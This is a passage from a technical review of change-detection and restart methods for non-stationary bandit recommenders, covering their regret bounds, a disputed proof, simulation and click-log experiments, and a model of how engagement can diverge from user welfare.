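The allowance $\varepsilon$ pulls the total back towards zero while the rate stays the same. With a baseline of 0.10 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, a rise to 0.30 adds 0.15 to the total per showing on average. After a rise to 0.14, the total still falls by 0.01 per showing on average, and only a chance run of clicks could trigger an alarm. The regret analysis therefore assumes that every change is at least $3\varepsilon$ and that the designer knows $\varepsilon$.

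M-UCB, by Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, does without a baseline. It looks at an option's last $w$ showings and raises an alarm if the numbers of clicks in the two halves differ by more than a threshold. But the recommended window still depends on the smallest change $d$:

$$w\approx\frac{4}{d^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(2KT^2)}+\sqrt{\ln(2T)}\right)^2$$

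For $K=2$ options, $T=50{,}000$ rounds and changes of at least 0.2, the window is about 6,700 showings, and the alarm requires a difference of 278 clicks. A rise from 0.10 to 0.30 takes about 1,390 showings to produce that difference, compared with 400 for the GLR test with its proved threshold. Cao and colleagues reasonably defend the parameter $d$ by arguing that small changes lose few clicks, so a designer can set $d$ to the smallest change worth noticing.

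GLR-klUCB, the method of Besson and colleagues, needs neither $\varepsilon$ nor a window length, because the GLR test tries every split. The test can detect a large change from a short run of recent showings, but needs a longer run for a small one. For the ordinary bandit, Besson and colleagues use klUCB, a variant of UCB that sets its margins with the same function $\mathrm{kl}$ and suits clicks better.

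They also found mistakes in the proof for CUSUM-UCB. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, but it treats the number of observations and the threshold as fixed when both are random.

### How often to look

CUSUM-UCB explores at random: in a share $\alpha$ of rounds it picks an option by lot. M-UCB, GLR-klUCB and DAL follow a timetable. Either way, the designer has to balance two losses. Forced rounds cost at most $\alpha T$ clicks. Meanwhile, the detector needs on the order of $\ln T/d^2$ showings of the option that has changed and gets one every $K/\alpha$ rounds. With $\Upsilon$ changes, the total loss is therefore of order

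$$\alpha T+\Upsilon\,\frac{K\ln T}{\alpha d^2}$$

Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt{\Upsilon K\ln T/T}$ makes this $\sqrt{\Upsilon KT\ln T}\,(1+1/d^2)$. Unfortunately, the formula contains $\Upsilon$, and the designer of a news page doesn't know how often tastes will change next year. GLR-klUCB replaces $\Upsilon$ with a count of its own restarts:

$$\alpha_k=\alpha_0\sqrt{\frac{kK\ln T}{T}}$$

where $k$ starts at 1 and goes up by one at each restart. The learner thus looks more often each time it detects a change. With $\alpha_0=1$, two options and 50,000 rounds, it starts with a forced showing of each option about every 96 rounds. After nine restarts, the interval is about 30.

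DAL's timetable is far sparser. Without contexts, its rate is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sqrt{kN}}{2\sqrt T\,(\ln T)^2}$$

With two test options and 50,000 rounds, the first cycle would last about 74,000 rounds. The learner shows each option once at the start, and unless an alarm goes off, the run ends before the next forced showing. Without an alarm, DAL would therefore get almost all its data from the bandit's own choices, which forced exploration is meant to prevent.

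*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the number of changes in a different way. After each restart, the gap between forced showings grows with the square root of the time since that restart. With two options and the tuning constant set to 1, the gap is 41 rounds after 400 rounds and 401 rounds after 40,000. A stretch of $\ell$ rounds contains about $2\sqrt\ell$ forced ones, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of rounds during a quiet run and increases again after every alarm. The drawback is that a change takes longer to notice after a long quiet period.

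Changes are also harder to detect in their setting. In a *restless* bandit, each option moves between states whether or not the learner shows it, and its reward depends on its state. A detector can therefore flag a routine fluctuation in reward as a change in the option's long-run average.

### Restarting one option or all of them

When an alarm sounds for one story, CUSUM-UCB erases only that story's record, while M-UCB and DAL erase everything. On a page with ten stories, erasing one record is better if one story has gone stale and readers still like the others as much as before. But if an election changes what the whole town wants to read, erasing one record leaves nine misleading ones, and each stays until its own story triggers an alarm. That can take a very long time for stories that appear only in forced rounds. A full restart clears all ten records at the first alarm, but the system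 must then relearn everything, even when only one story has changed.

Besson and colleagues built both versions of GLR-klUCB and found them competitive in simulations, though their guarantee is slightly weaker for the version that restarts one option. Huang and colleagues, whose modular design came before DAL, restart every option. They argue that restarting only some options helps only if the designer knows what kind of change to expect.

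They also advise against waiting to see whether the best option has changed before restarting, because finding the new best option is about as hard as learning from scratch. A learner of this kind therefore restarts during the August slump in click rates, while META would not.

If the designer knows that all click rates always change together, forced exploration is unnecessary, because clicks on the current favourite reveal every change. Besson and colleagues cite earlier work that drops forced exploration for this reason and achieves regret that grows only logarithmically on some problems. Without that assumption, such a learner would miss a change that affects only a story it rarely shows.

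### The regret bound and its conditions

Let $R_B(n)$ be the ordinary bandit's regret bound over $n$ rounds without changes. With $N_T$ changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DAL's dynamic regret is

$$R_T=\tilde O\left((N_T+1)\,R_B\!\left(\frac{T}{N_T+1}\right)+D\sqrt{|C|\,N\,(N_T+1)\,T}\right)$$

where $D$ is the largest gap between the average rewards of any two options, $|C|$ is the number of contexts, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The first term is what the bandit would lose if someone restarted it at the exact moment of every change, with the changes evenly spaced. The second is the price of finding the changes. For a standard bandit with $K$ options, $R_B(n)$ is of order $\sqrt{Kn}$, and both terms come to about $\sqrt{K(N_T+1)T}$.

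This matches the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that even a learner given the exact times of the changes in advance can't achieve a slower rate. So where the upper bound applies, not knowing those times adds only constant and logarithmic factors.

It applies if the changes are large enough and far enough apart. Each change must shift the average of at least one monitored history by a noticeable amount that does not shrink as the run gets longer. The detector needs $m$ observations before a change and $\ell$ after it, so the first change must come after more than $m$ cycles, and later changes must be roughly $\ell+m$ cycles apart. With contexts, the gaps must be longer so that even the rarest kind of reader appears often enough.

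These conditions are hard to meet in runs of practical length. For GLR-klUCB with two options, changes of 0.2 and $\alpha_0=1$, the proof requires more than 400,000 rounds between changes, which is impossible in a run of 50,000. Only runs of several million rounds can satisfy it. DAL needs even longer runs because its timetable is sparser. If its detector needs 100 observations of each of two options before the first change, the run must last about 27 billion rounds. The theorem describes how regret grows in very long runs, so it gives no guarantee for a site with 50,000 visitors.

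Gerogiannis and colleagues do not impose the spacing condition in their experiments, and they use a false-alarm level of $1/\sqrt T$, whereas the theorem requires one below $1/T$. A method can still work well when its theorem's conditions don't hold. For example, if the detector misses the first of two changes that come close together, it may still catch the second, as Huang and colleagues observed in simulations.

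The bound for GLR-klUCB also grows as changes get smaller, even though a smaller change usually does less harm. It contains the factor $1/d^2$ from the balancing calculation, which is 25 for changes of 0.2 and 10,000 for changes of 0.01. Besson and colleagues suspect that the factor comes from a limitation of the proof, which requires the learner to detect every change.

The theorem does not cover steady drift. If a click rate changes very little in each round, recent data look almost constant, and a detector can restart the learner once the total change is large enough to detect. If the rate changes quickly, the estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm, and a learner that discounts old data should do better.

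### The promise of MASTER

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, offered a way around all these conditions. Their method, MASTER, takes an ordinary learner and turns it into one for changing environments. They stated that, up to logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\;\;V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\right\}$$

where $L$ is the number of stretches without a change and $V$ is the total variation. The learner needs to know neither of them, and the changes can be as small or as close together as they like. The result covered many settings besides plain bandits, including ones where a choice affects which situation the learner faces next.

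To catch improvements in neglected options, MASTER starts fresh copies of the learner, which try every option. It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, and randomly starts copies of many different lengths within each block. A block of 1,024 rounds has 64 slots for copies that last 16 rounds. In the simplest case, each slot gets a copy with probability $\sqrt{16/1024}=1/8$, so about eight copies run. When copies overlap, the shortest one chooses and learns while the others pause. The copies vary in length because smaller changes take longer to detect.

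Two tests decide when to restart. Like UCB, each copy keeps an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. If nothing has changed, no copy should earn much more than the lowest such estimate since the block began, so Test 1 raises an alarm when a finished copy does. Test 2 raises an alarm when rewards since the start of the block fall too far short of the optimistic estimates. For a copy of length $2^m$, the threshold for Test 1 is

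$$54\,(\log_2T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(2^m)$$

where $\rho(t)$ is the learner's average regret bound over $t$ rounds and is never below $1/\sqrt t$. Test 2 has a third of that threshold for a stretch of the same length.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that, with these constants, the lowest possible threshold in a run of a million rounds is about 15.6 for Test 1 and 5.2 for Test 2. Both tests compare averages that lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 1 and neither test can raise an alarm, so MASTER restarts only when its timetable starts a new block. According to their theorem, a run must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before both tests can work, and 143 billion if the learner is UCB with two options.

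The regret bound has a similar problem. With the constants and logarithms restored, it is at least

$$24\,(\log_2T+1)\,\ln T\,\sqrt T\,(1+15\ln T)$$

For a million rounds, the bound is about 1.4 billion clicks, but a learner can lose at most one click per round. The bound stays above $T$ until about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds, which would take a page with 10,000 visitors a second more than a thousand years. A sharper proof might lower the bound, but it wouldn't change the thresholds, which are part of the algorithm. A designer who wanted working tests would have to change the algorithm.

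### The disputed proof

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) then reported an error in Wei and Luo's proof of MASTER's regret bound. The proof has to show that, once a neglected option has become much better, a new copy of the right length soon starts and triggers Test 1. Lemma 17 in the proof treats the slots as independent coin tosses with a fixed chance of success. If that chance is 1/8, the first copy starts after eight slots on average.

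But the lemma covers only slots that begin while the block is still running, and a block ends early if a test raises an alarm. Whether that happens depends on which copies have run, and therefore on the tosses. Blocks that last a long time are more likely than average to have had few copies that could trigger an alarm. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that, if the block is still running, the tosses are no longer independent and their chance of success differs from the one in the lemma. They argue that dropping this condition doesn't help, because a new block begins after an alarm and its slots need not line up with the old ones.

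The objection may be less damaging than it first appears. A block's survival depends on copies that have already run, so survival alone leaves the toss for a slot that is about to begin with a 1/8 chance of success. But the lemma also requires that the learner's shortfall has appeared by the round in question, and a copy that starts in that round can influence whether it has. A proof that took the tosses in order and ignored the round in which the shortfall first appears might avoid both difficulties. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt there is an easy repair and think the bound may need a completely different proof.

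The theorem may still be true even though its proof is faulty, and the calculation about the thresholds holds either way. But the general claim that almost any optimistic learner can achieve near-optimal regret in almost any setting, without prior knowledge, is now unsupported. For plain and contextual bandits, near-optimal regret without prior knowledge does not depend on MASTER. Wei and Luo credit two specialised methods from 2019 with achieving it first, each with its own proof, and META's guarantee for plain bandits also has a separate proof.

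One of the 2019 methods, AdSwitch, sets aside options that look inferior and occasionally shows one of them many times in a row to check for a change of a randomly chosen size. It needs no minimum spacing between changes and its bound has no $1/d^2$ factor, but its detector is very slow. Besson and colleagues put AdSwitch's running time at order $KT^4$, compared with $KT^2$ for GLR-klUCB. With two options and 50,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about $10^{19}$ operations for AdSwitch and five billion for GLR-klUCB.

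## Simulations and replayed click logs: how well detection and restarting perform

The guarantees for detect-and-restart methods apply to runs of millions or billions of rounds, so an editor can't use them to predict how such a method will do over the next 50,000 visits. Experiments can help with that prediction, and researchers run them in simulations and on replayed click logs.

### Simulated users and replayed clicks

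In a simulation, the researcher sets a click rate for every option in every round, including the changes, and a program generates users' clicks at those rates. Because she knows the true rates, she can calculate dynamic regret and check which changes the detector found. But the result depends on the changes she chose. Large, rare changes favour a detector, while fast, continual drift favours a learner that gradually gives old data less weight.

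Replay tests a new learner on clicks that real readers made in the past. It needs a log from a period when the site chose each story at random, with equal chances for every candidate. The procedure is:

1. Take the next event in the log: a reader, the candidate stories, the story the site showed her and whether she clicked.
2. Give the new learner the reader's data and the candidates, but hide the story shown and the click.
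3. Let the learner choose a story.
4. If its choice matches the story in the log, reveal the click or its absence, add it to the score and let the learner update its estimates.
5. If it doesn't match, discard the event and leave the learner as it was.

Because the site chose at random, whether an event matches doesn't depend on how likely the reader was to click, so the matched events are a fair sample. But with 20 candidates, only about one event in 20 matches, so a log of 50,000 events shrinks to about 2,500. At a click rate of 4%, that leaves about 100 clicks, with a standard error of 10. A learner that is really 10% better than its rival could easily score lower.

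Discarding events also leaves the learner with fewer observations between changes in taste. If tastes shift after every 5,000 logged events, the learner gets only about 250 observations before the next shift, so adapting can look harder in replay than it would be on the live page.

The readers in the log also can't react to the new learner. If it would have led with the celebrity trial for a month, the log can't show how that month would have affected readers, because they saw the stories the site picked instead. Replay can therefore test how a learner copes with tastes that change by themselves, but not whether the learner would change them. A simulation has the same limitation unless the researcher programs the users to react, and none of the simulations below include such reactions.

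### Four planted changes

Besson and colleagues simulated two small problems, each with three options and four evenly spaced changes. One option changed at a time in the first, and all three changed together in the second. They also generated many random problems with five options and up to six changes. The table gives the average regret after 20,000 rounds.

| Method | One option changes | All options change | Random problems |
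|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB, restarted at the true change times | 84 | 95 | – |
| klUCB, never restarted | 998 | 541 | 515 |
| Sliding-window klUCB | 465 | 457 | 826 |
| GLR-klUCB (detects and restarts) | 460 | 443 | 611 |
| GLR-klUCB with a tenth of the forced exploration | – | – | 252 |

In the first two columns, detection performs about as well as the sliding window. That is a good result for GLR-klUCB, because Besson and colleagues used the number of changes to set the window's length but did not give GLR-klUCB that number. GLR-klUCB still lost about five times as much as a learner that restarted at exactly the right moments. When one option changed at a time, it restarted only 2.1 times on average, so it missed about half of the four changes, but its loss was still less than half of klUCB's.

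Older detectors were unreliable. In the second problem, CUSUM with a small allowance restarted 15 times for four changes. M-UCB with a short window never restarted and lost 1,813 clicks, more than three times as many as plain klUCB. AdSwitch, whose guarantee needs no minimum spacing between changes, also did badly. Besson and colleagues had to simplify it to run it for 5,000 rounds, and the simplified version lost 1,339 clicks on the first problem, compared with 270 for klUCB and 199 for GLR-klUCB.

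On the random problems, the learner that ignored change beat every method designed to handle it. Besson and colleagues point out that the best option may never change in some of these problems, so restarting would gain nothing. Forced exploration caused most of GLR-klUCB's regret. When they cut it from about 5% of rounds to 0.5%, regret fell from 611 to 252, and the learner restarted almost as often as before (2.9 times instead of 3.1). The clicks from its ordinary choices were evidently enough to detect most of the changes it could catch. A designer can't count on this if options the learner has dropped may improve.

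### Detection Augmented Learning at 50,000 rounds

The broadest tests so far are those of DAL, the method that adds a detector and forced exploration to any ordinary bandit. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 rounds on eleven simulated benchmarks, averaging the results of 15 runs on each. In the standard benchmarks, the learner chose among 100 options, each described by ten numbers. Changes came at random times, on average about every 76, 660 or 5,700 rounds, depending on the setting. In other runs, preferences drifted steadily from one state to another.

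The competing methods included sliding windows, discounting, restarts on a fixed schedule and MASTER. DAL had the lowest regret or came close to it throughout, whether it used the GLR test or a related test that adds up the evidence from every possible split instead of taking the largest. Its lead shrank as changes became more frequent, because it missed more of the short stretches between them.

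Its win over MASTER means little because Gerogiannis and colleagues had shown that MASTER's tests can't raise an alarm in a run this short. The wins over discounting and sliding windows are more meaningful because several of those methods were given advance information about how much the rewards would change.

The simulations also made changes easy to detect. In most of them, each change redrew the preferences for all options, so the current favourite's rewards nearly always shifted. In the linear benchmark, a redraw typically moves an option's average reward by several times the noise in a single observation. Clicks are much noisier, so a change in click rate takes far more showings to detect.

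DAL's forced exploration contributed little to these results. With ten test options and no alarm, the second set of forced showings would come only after about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the run, so the bandit's own choices must have triggered most of the alarms. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how DAL performs when a neglected option becomes the best, which is the case forced exploration is meant to handle.

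### What the probes caught

Gerogiannis and colleagues isolated forced exploration in one set of runs, on the linear benchmark with rare changes, by giving the detectors data only from the forced showings, or *probes*. They compared two ways of allocating the probes. Round-robin probing shows the ten test options in a fixed order. Adaptive probing works in blocks of 15 showings. It shows each option once, then uses the other five showings on the options with the strongest or most variable evidence of a change.

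Over 50,000 rounds, round-robin probing detected an average of 5.1 of 9.3 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. Adaptive probing detected 6.3, with a mean delay of 1,030 rounds. These delays leave out missed changes, so they make both methods look faster than they are. Changes this large take only a few observations to detect, so most of the delay was probably spent waiting for the right probe. About a quarter of the stretches between changes last less than 1,624 rounds, which helps explain why so many changes were missed.

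In the main comparison, which ran for 50,000 rounds, adaptive probing caught more changes than round-robin probing but did not earn more reward. Its regret was 3,083, compared with 3,055 for round-robin. Adaptive probing did better only in longer runs. At a million rounds, it lowered regret from 20,989 to 18,320, and in the detection test it cut the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288, though it still missed about two of the 15.7 changes.

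### Faster drift

Restarting loses its advantage when preferences drift constantly. Gerogiannis and colleagues changed the numbers describing users' preferences by a small random amount in every round, and compared DAL with WeightUCB, a method that gives older observations less weight. They gave WeightUCB information about how much the preferences would change in each run.

The experiments used three reward models: a linear formula, the same kind of formula passed through an S-shaped curve, and yes-or-no rewards like clicks. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB lost 7.3 times as much as DAL in the S-curve model and 3.4 times as much in the yes-or-no model. With larger steps, it did better than DAL in the linear and yes-or-no models but stayed 3–4% behind in the S-curve model.

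This happens only when the drift is fast. In the linear model, WeightUCB pulls ahead once the random steps exceed about 0.1, on a scale where the preference vector has a length of at most 1. Steps of that size cover a distance of 1 in roughly 140 rounds. A busy front page may get 140 visits in a few seconds, and tastes don't change that much in so short a time. But a learner that models a single reader might need a month to collect 140 visits, and her interests could well have changed by then.

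### Click data from Yahoo, Criteo and Zozo

DAL's tests also include nine real-world datasets. Five cover subjects such as share prices and processor settings. The other four come from clicks on Yahoo's front page, adverts handled by the advertising company Criteo, and recommendations at the fashion retailer Zozo. In *DAL*, an earlier paper on the method, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how they built each one, and only one of the four is a true replay.

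| Benchmark | Where the rewards come from | Where the changes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo R6A, 64 stories | Smoothed click rates estimated from the log | The log, after heavy filtering |
| Yahoo R6B, 51 stories | Logged clicks, by replay | The log, with the days interleaved |
| Criteo adverts | A regression model fitted to the log, plus noise | Artificial changes inserted at random times |
| Zozo, 80 adverts | Whether the log shows a click on the advert within one second | The log |

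The Criteo benchmark is essentially a simulation that starts from real data. Each inserted change flips the sign of 60% of the model's coefficients, as if most of what attracted people to an advert suddenly began to put them off. A change this large is easy to detect, so a detector's good results on it are predictable even without a log of real clicks.

The changes in R6A are real, but the researchers removed stories that stayed on top for too many periods and stories with unusually high click rates. A learner could safely have kept choosing such stories, so the top story changes more often in the benchmark than it did on Yahoo's page. In R6B, the researchers took events from different days in turn to cover more days within 50,000 rounds. Consecutive readers in the test may therefore have visited on different days, and interest in a story that lasted one afternoon is spread through the whole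 run. They also picked the 51 stories by their click rates in the test data itself, and a story could qualify with as few as two showings.

The earlier paper reports that DAL performed best on all nine datasets. The later paper reports more cautiously that DAL's curves were the lowest or closely overlapped those of the leading methods. Both papers plot the click-data results without stating totals, so neither gives a figure for how many extra clicks a site might gain.

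An independent test on the R6A log gave a similar result. Besson and colleagues summarise work by Seznec and colleagues (2020), who estimated click rates from nine nights in May 2009, between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when most stories were losing readers. GLR-klUCB with no forced exploration did best on all nine nights, though a method designed for declining rewards almost matched it. When options only get worse, a learner has no reason to check the ones it has dropped. Running without forced exploration would be risky in the morning, when new stories arrive and gain readers.

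### Tastes that return every week

Discarding old data is a mistake if it will soon be useful again. Shen and colleagues tested this with check-ins from the location app Foursquare in New York and Tokyo, collected over ten months, and with viewing records from the video app Kwai. In each round, the learner had to pick the right category from 25. The scores below are multiples of the expected score of a random choice.

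| Method | Kwai videos | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, which assumes fixed preferences | 3.02 | 4.70 | 10.44 |
| DLinUCB, which drops models after a detected change | 2.22 | 4.07 | 7.96 |
| ADTS, which tends to drop what it learned before the last change | 1.46 | 2.90 | 6.49 |
| HyperBandit+, which takes the day and time as input | 5.08 | 8.49 | 14.00 |

Both change-detecting methods did worse than LinUCB on all three datasets, DLinUCB by 13–26% and ADTS by 38–52%. They can detect that Saturday differs from Friday, but if they discard what they learned about weekdays, they have to learn it again on Monday. LinUCB keeps an average of the whole week, which is slightly wrong on most days but never far off. HyperBandit+ divides the week into 35 slots and uses a neural network to produce a different set of preferences for each.

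Some of HyperBandit+'s lead has other causes, since it also trains in advance on artificial data from a language model and learns hidden features of each category. When Shen and colleagues froze the network that handles time at its initial values, the Tokyo score fell only from 14.0 to 13.7, still far above LinUCB's. The Kwai test was also bound to favour a method that expects weekly cycles, because they built its 16 weeks by resampling a single week in August 2020.

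The comparison didn't include DAL or GLR-klUCB, which are newer than DLinUCB and ADTS. But a full restart in these methods also erases everything they have learned, so weekly cycles are likely to hurt them. A simple remedy is to give a contextual bandit the day of the week as context and use the detector only for changes that can't be predicted from the calendar.

The Foursquare data records visits to places that nobody recommended, a weakness that replay avoids. The test counts a suggestion as right if the user went to that kind of place anyway and as wrong otherwise, even if she would have welcomed the suggestion.

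### Comparing two learners on a live site

None of these comparisons of detection methods tested a learner on live users. Target's two-week test did, but it compared a bandit with a fixed layout, so it doesn't show whether detecting changes and restarting would have helped.

A site would usually choose between two learners by running an A/B test, which assigns users to them at random and compares their click rates. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that such a test can pick the wrong learner if both train on the same pool of data. Sites often share data this way because separate pools would give each learner less data and require maintaining two sets of models.

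Suppose a *greedy* learner has two stories, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4. It shows each once, then always shows the one with the higher observed click rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better story gets no click on its first showing and the worse one does. The worse story's observed rate then always stays above the better story's rate of zero, so the learner never shows the better story again and loses an average of 0.2 clicks a round. Over 100,000 rounds, this accident alone loses the learner about 3,200 clicks on average.

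When the greedy learner runs beside a learner that explores, the explorer keeps showing both stories from time to time, and its results go into the shared pool. The better story's average climbs to 0.6, and the greedy learner switches to it without having lost any clicks to experiments. The explorer keeps losing clicks to its own experiments, so it finishes the test with fewer. If the site then uses the greedy learner for everyone, the exploration stops.

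Li and colleagues prove that this reversal holds generally for explorers such as UCB. When run alone, the greedy learner has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. With shared data, its regret stays below a constant, while the explorer's still grows at least as fast as $\log T$. The test ranks the learners correctly when the worse one explores too much, because sharing data doesn't remove the regret from its extra exploration.

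Their theorems assume fixed click rates, but the same mechanism could easily put a detect-and-restart method at a disadvantage in an A/B test with a shared data pool. The method loses clicks on its forced showings, while its rival would also receive the data on any changes they reveal. The test might then favour a learner that would miss those changes on its own.

This kind of leakage happens in practice. Li and colleagues describe a field experiment by Brennan and colleagues in which a large recommendation system began showing some users more recent content. Users whose algorithm had not changed also started to consume more of it, because both versions learned from the same data. The researchers had assigned whole countries to one version or the other, so it is unlikely that friends were passing the new items on.

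Running the two learners in alternate weeks would separate them, but a change in tastes between the weeks could then affect which one appears better. Li and colleagues suggest an easier check, in which the site gradually moves more users to the apparent winner and watches the overall click rate. If the rate falls as the winner's share grows, the winner was probably benefiting from the other learner's exploration.

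Even a perfectly fair test would show only which learner collects more reward. In the experiments on user data, the reward was a click, a check-in or a video played for more than twice its length, and none of these experiments measured whether the users were better off.

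## Theory: when engagement stops measuring welfare

When people stay on a feed longer than they meant to, a server log records the extra minutes in the same way as the minutes they were glad to spend, so a learner rewarded for time is rewarded for both. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out when this matters. The model assumes that the platform's owners only want to make users happy. They still go wrong, because they can observe how long people stay but not what people get out of it.

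Welfare here is defined in a model rather than measured. Kleinberg and colleagues define it as the value a user gets from a session, as she would judge it on reflection, minus the value of what she could have done with the time instead.

### Two selves and one session

The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Items such as posts or videos arrive one after another. With probability $p$, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she moves on to the next without asking herself whether she wants it. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, her real interest continues with probability $q$. While it lasts, an item is worth $v$ to her on average, and after that it is worth nothing. Every item takes time that is worth $W$ to her elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content, as with potato chips, and $q$ its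 *span*.

A session therefore has two stretches. The first lasts as long as her interest. It includes at least $k$ items with probability $q^{k-1}$, and adding up these probabilities gives an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, each with a net gain of $v-W$. The second stretch lasts as long as one item after another catches her impulsive self. It includes at least $k$ items with probability $p^k$, so it averages $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$. Together:

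$$\text{session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, she doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

With $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, she wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The third column of the table shows what happens when only the pull $p$ increases. In the last column, items with more pull are also better, with $v=2+0.8p$.

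| Pull $p$ | Session length | Welfare, $v$ fixed at 2 | Welfare, $v$ rising with $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

With $v$ fixed, sessions double in length while their value to the user falls to zero. If the pull rises above 5/6, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only the pull varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero welfare. Judged by session length, such a user would seem increasingly satisfied until she deleted her account.

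### When engagement and welfare rise together

In the last column, welfare peaks at 6 when $p=0.5$, then declines. Sessions keep getting longer until they reach about 13.6 items, when welfare is zero and she quits here too. Longer sessions therefore go with higher welfare only until $p=0.5$. Session lengths are the same in both cases, so a platform that raised $p$ from 0 to 0.5 would see sessions grow from five items to six but couldn't tell whether welfare had risen by 1 or fallen by 1.

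When users feel no impulsive pull ($p=0$), improving the content can raise both engagement and welfare. If $q$ goes from 0.8 to 0.85 and $v$ from 2 to 2.05, the average session grows from 5 items to 6.7 and welfare from 5 to 7. But engagement can also rise while welfare falls. For example, a platform could replace one good instructional video with a long series that covers the same ground. With $q=0.9$ and $v=1.3$, the average session lasts 10 items, but welfare is only 3.

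Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement can conflict with maximising welfare only if the most engaging content has more pull than the best content, or holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item. Maximising engagement does little harm if everything in a platform's catalogue has little pull and roughly equal value. For instance, if pull ($p$) never exceeds 0.1, value ($v$) stays within 0.1 of 2 and the best sessions average five items, their bound limits the welfare loss to about 1.2, compared with a total of around 5.

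*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) models Netflix and describes another way engagement and benefit can rise together. A weak recommender shows many viewers a popular default, while a better one shows them the title they would like best, so they watch more. Part of the proof relies on a bonus that makes viewers more likely to watch any recommended title. Because of the bonus, some people watch even though their best title is slightly less appealing than doing something else. They gain too if the bonus represents time saved on searching, but if it's only a nudge, they would have been slightly better off with the alternative.

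### Whether to count the impulsive self

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, so they assign no value to the pleasure of the extra items. Counting that pleasure changes the result. If each extra item gives her pleasure worth $e$, her net loss from it falls from $W$ to $W-e$. At $p=0.8$ with $v$ fixed, welfare is 1 if $e=0$, 3 if $e=0.5$ and 5 if $e=1$. When $e$ is above 1, more pull makes her better off, and engagement no longer conflicts with welfare.

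There is a good case for siding with the reflective self when people regret a session afterwards or pay for software that locks them out. But the reflective self can also undervalue light entertainment. A nurse may tell a researcher that she ought to read about pension reform after a night shift, yet be better off with an hour of cat videos. The model can't settle which self is right, because it assumes an answer. It does show that the disagreement is about whether an unplanned item is worth more or less to the user than the time it takes.

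The model also assumes that the user can predict how much she will gain from a visit, which keeps her from ending up below zero. If the pull is 0.9 but she thinks it is 0.8, she keeps coming back for sessions that last 14 items on average and leave her worse off by 4. The platform therefore misses the warning it would have had if she had left.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that large behavioural logs disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. That would make a high $p$ common. But some recorded choices may be more deliberate than others. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective self decides whether to open an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it.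 If people behave this way, a click is better evidence of what they want than the time they then spend on the item. Users in this model can also look ahead and steer the algorithm through their choices, and the paper studies how much foresight they need.

### An alarm on the wrong signal

In the two-selves model, a change detector that monitors only engagement can miss a loss of welfare. Suppose $v$ falls from 2 to 1.2 while $p=0$ and $q=0.8$. Welfare falls from 5 to 1, but sessions still average five items, because $v$ doesn't appear in the formula for their length.

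If the pull rises instead, sessions get longer and the detector may well raise an alarm. But a full restart, as in Gerogiannis and colleagues' design, keeps the same reward, so the learner goes back to the content with the longest sessions.

A site could instead run the detector on survey answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site asks users after one session in every 1,000 whether they were satisfied. It has 16,000 answers, 70% of them positive, when the share of satisfied users drops to 65%. The site applies the likelihood ratio test described earlier, with the practical threshold of Besson and colleagues and a false-alarm level of 0.001. If the observed shares match the true ones, the test detects the drop after about 5,000 new answers, when the statistic is 21.9 and the threshold 21.8.

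Collecting those 5,000 answers takes five million sessions. A service with a million sessions a day would wait five days, which is tolerable, but one with 10,000 a day would wait 500 days. Detecting a drop to 60% would take only about 1,000 answers. Looking for the cause of a drop is harder, because if the site divides its 16,000 answers equally among twenty kinds of content, each has a history of only 800. For a drop from 70% to 65%, the statistic would level off at about 4.5, far below the threshold, however many new answers came in.

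When a fall in the share of satisfied users triggers the survey alarm, the system's reward stays the same, so someone has to decide what to reward instead. They should first check who answered the survey, because the share can also fall when a different group of users starts responding.

### What a few answers can reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using scarce survey answers to find out what kind of content a platform has, and then deciding how far to trust its plentiful engagement data. One way is to check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. In the worked example with $v=2$, satisfaction rises with session length when $p$ is below 0.8, doesn't depend on it when $p$ is 0.8, and falls with it when $p$ is above 0.8.

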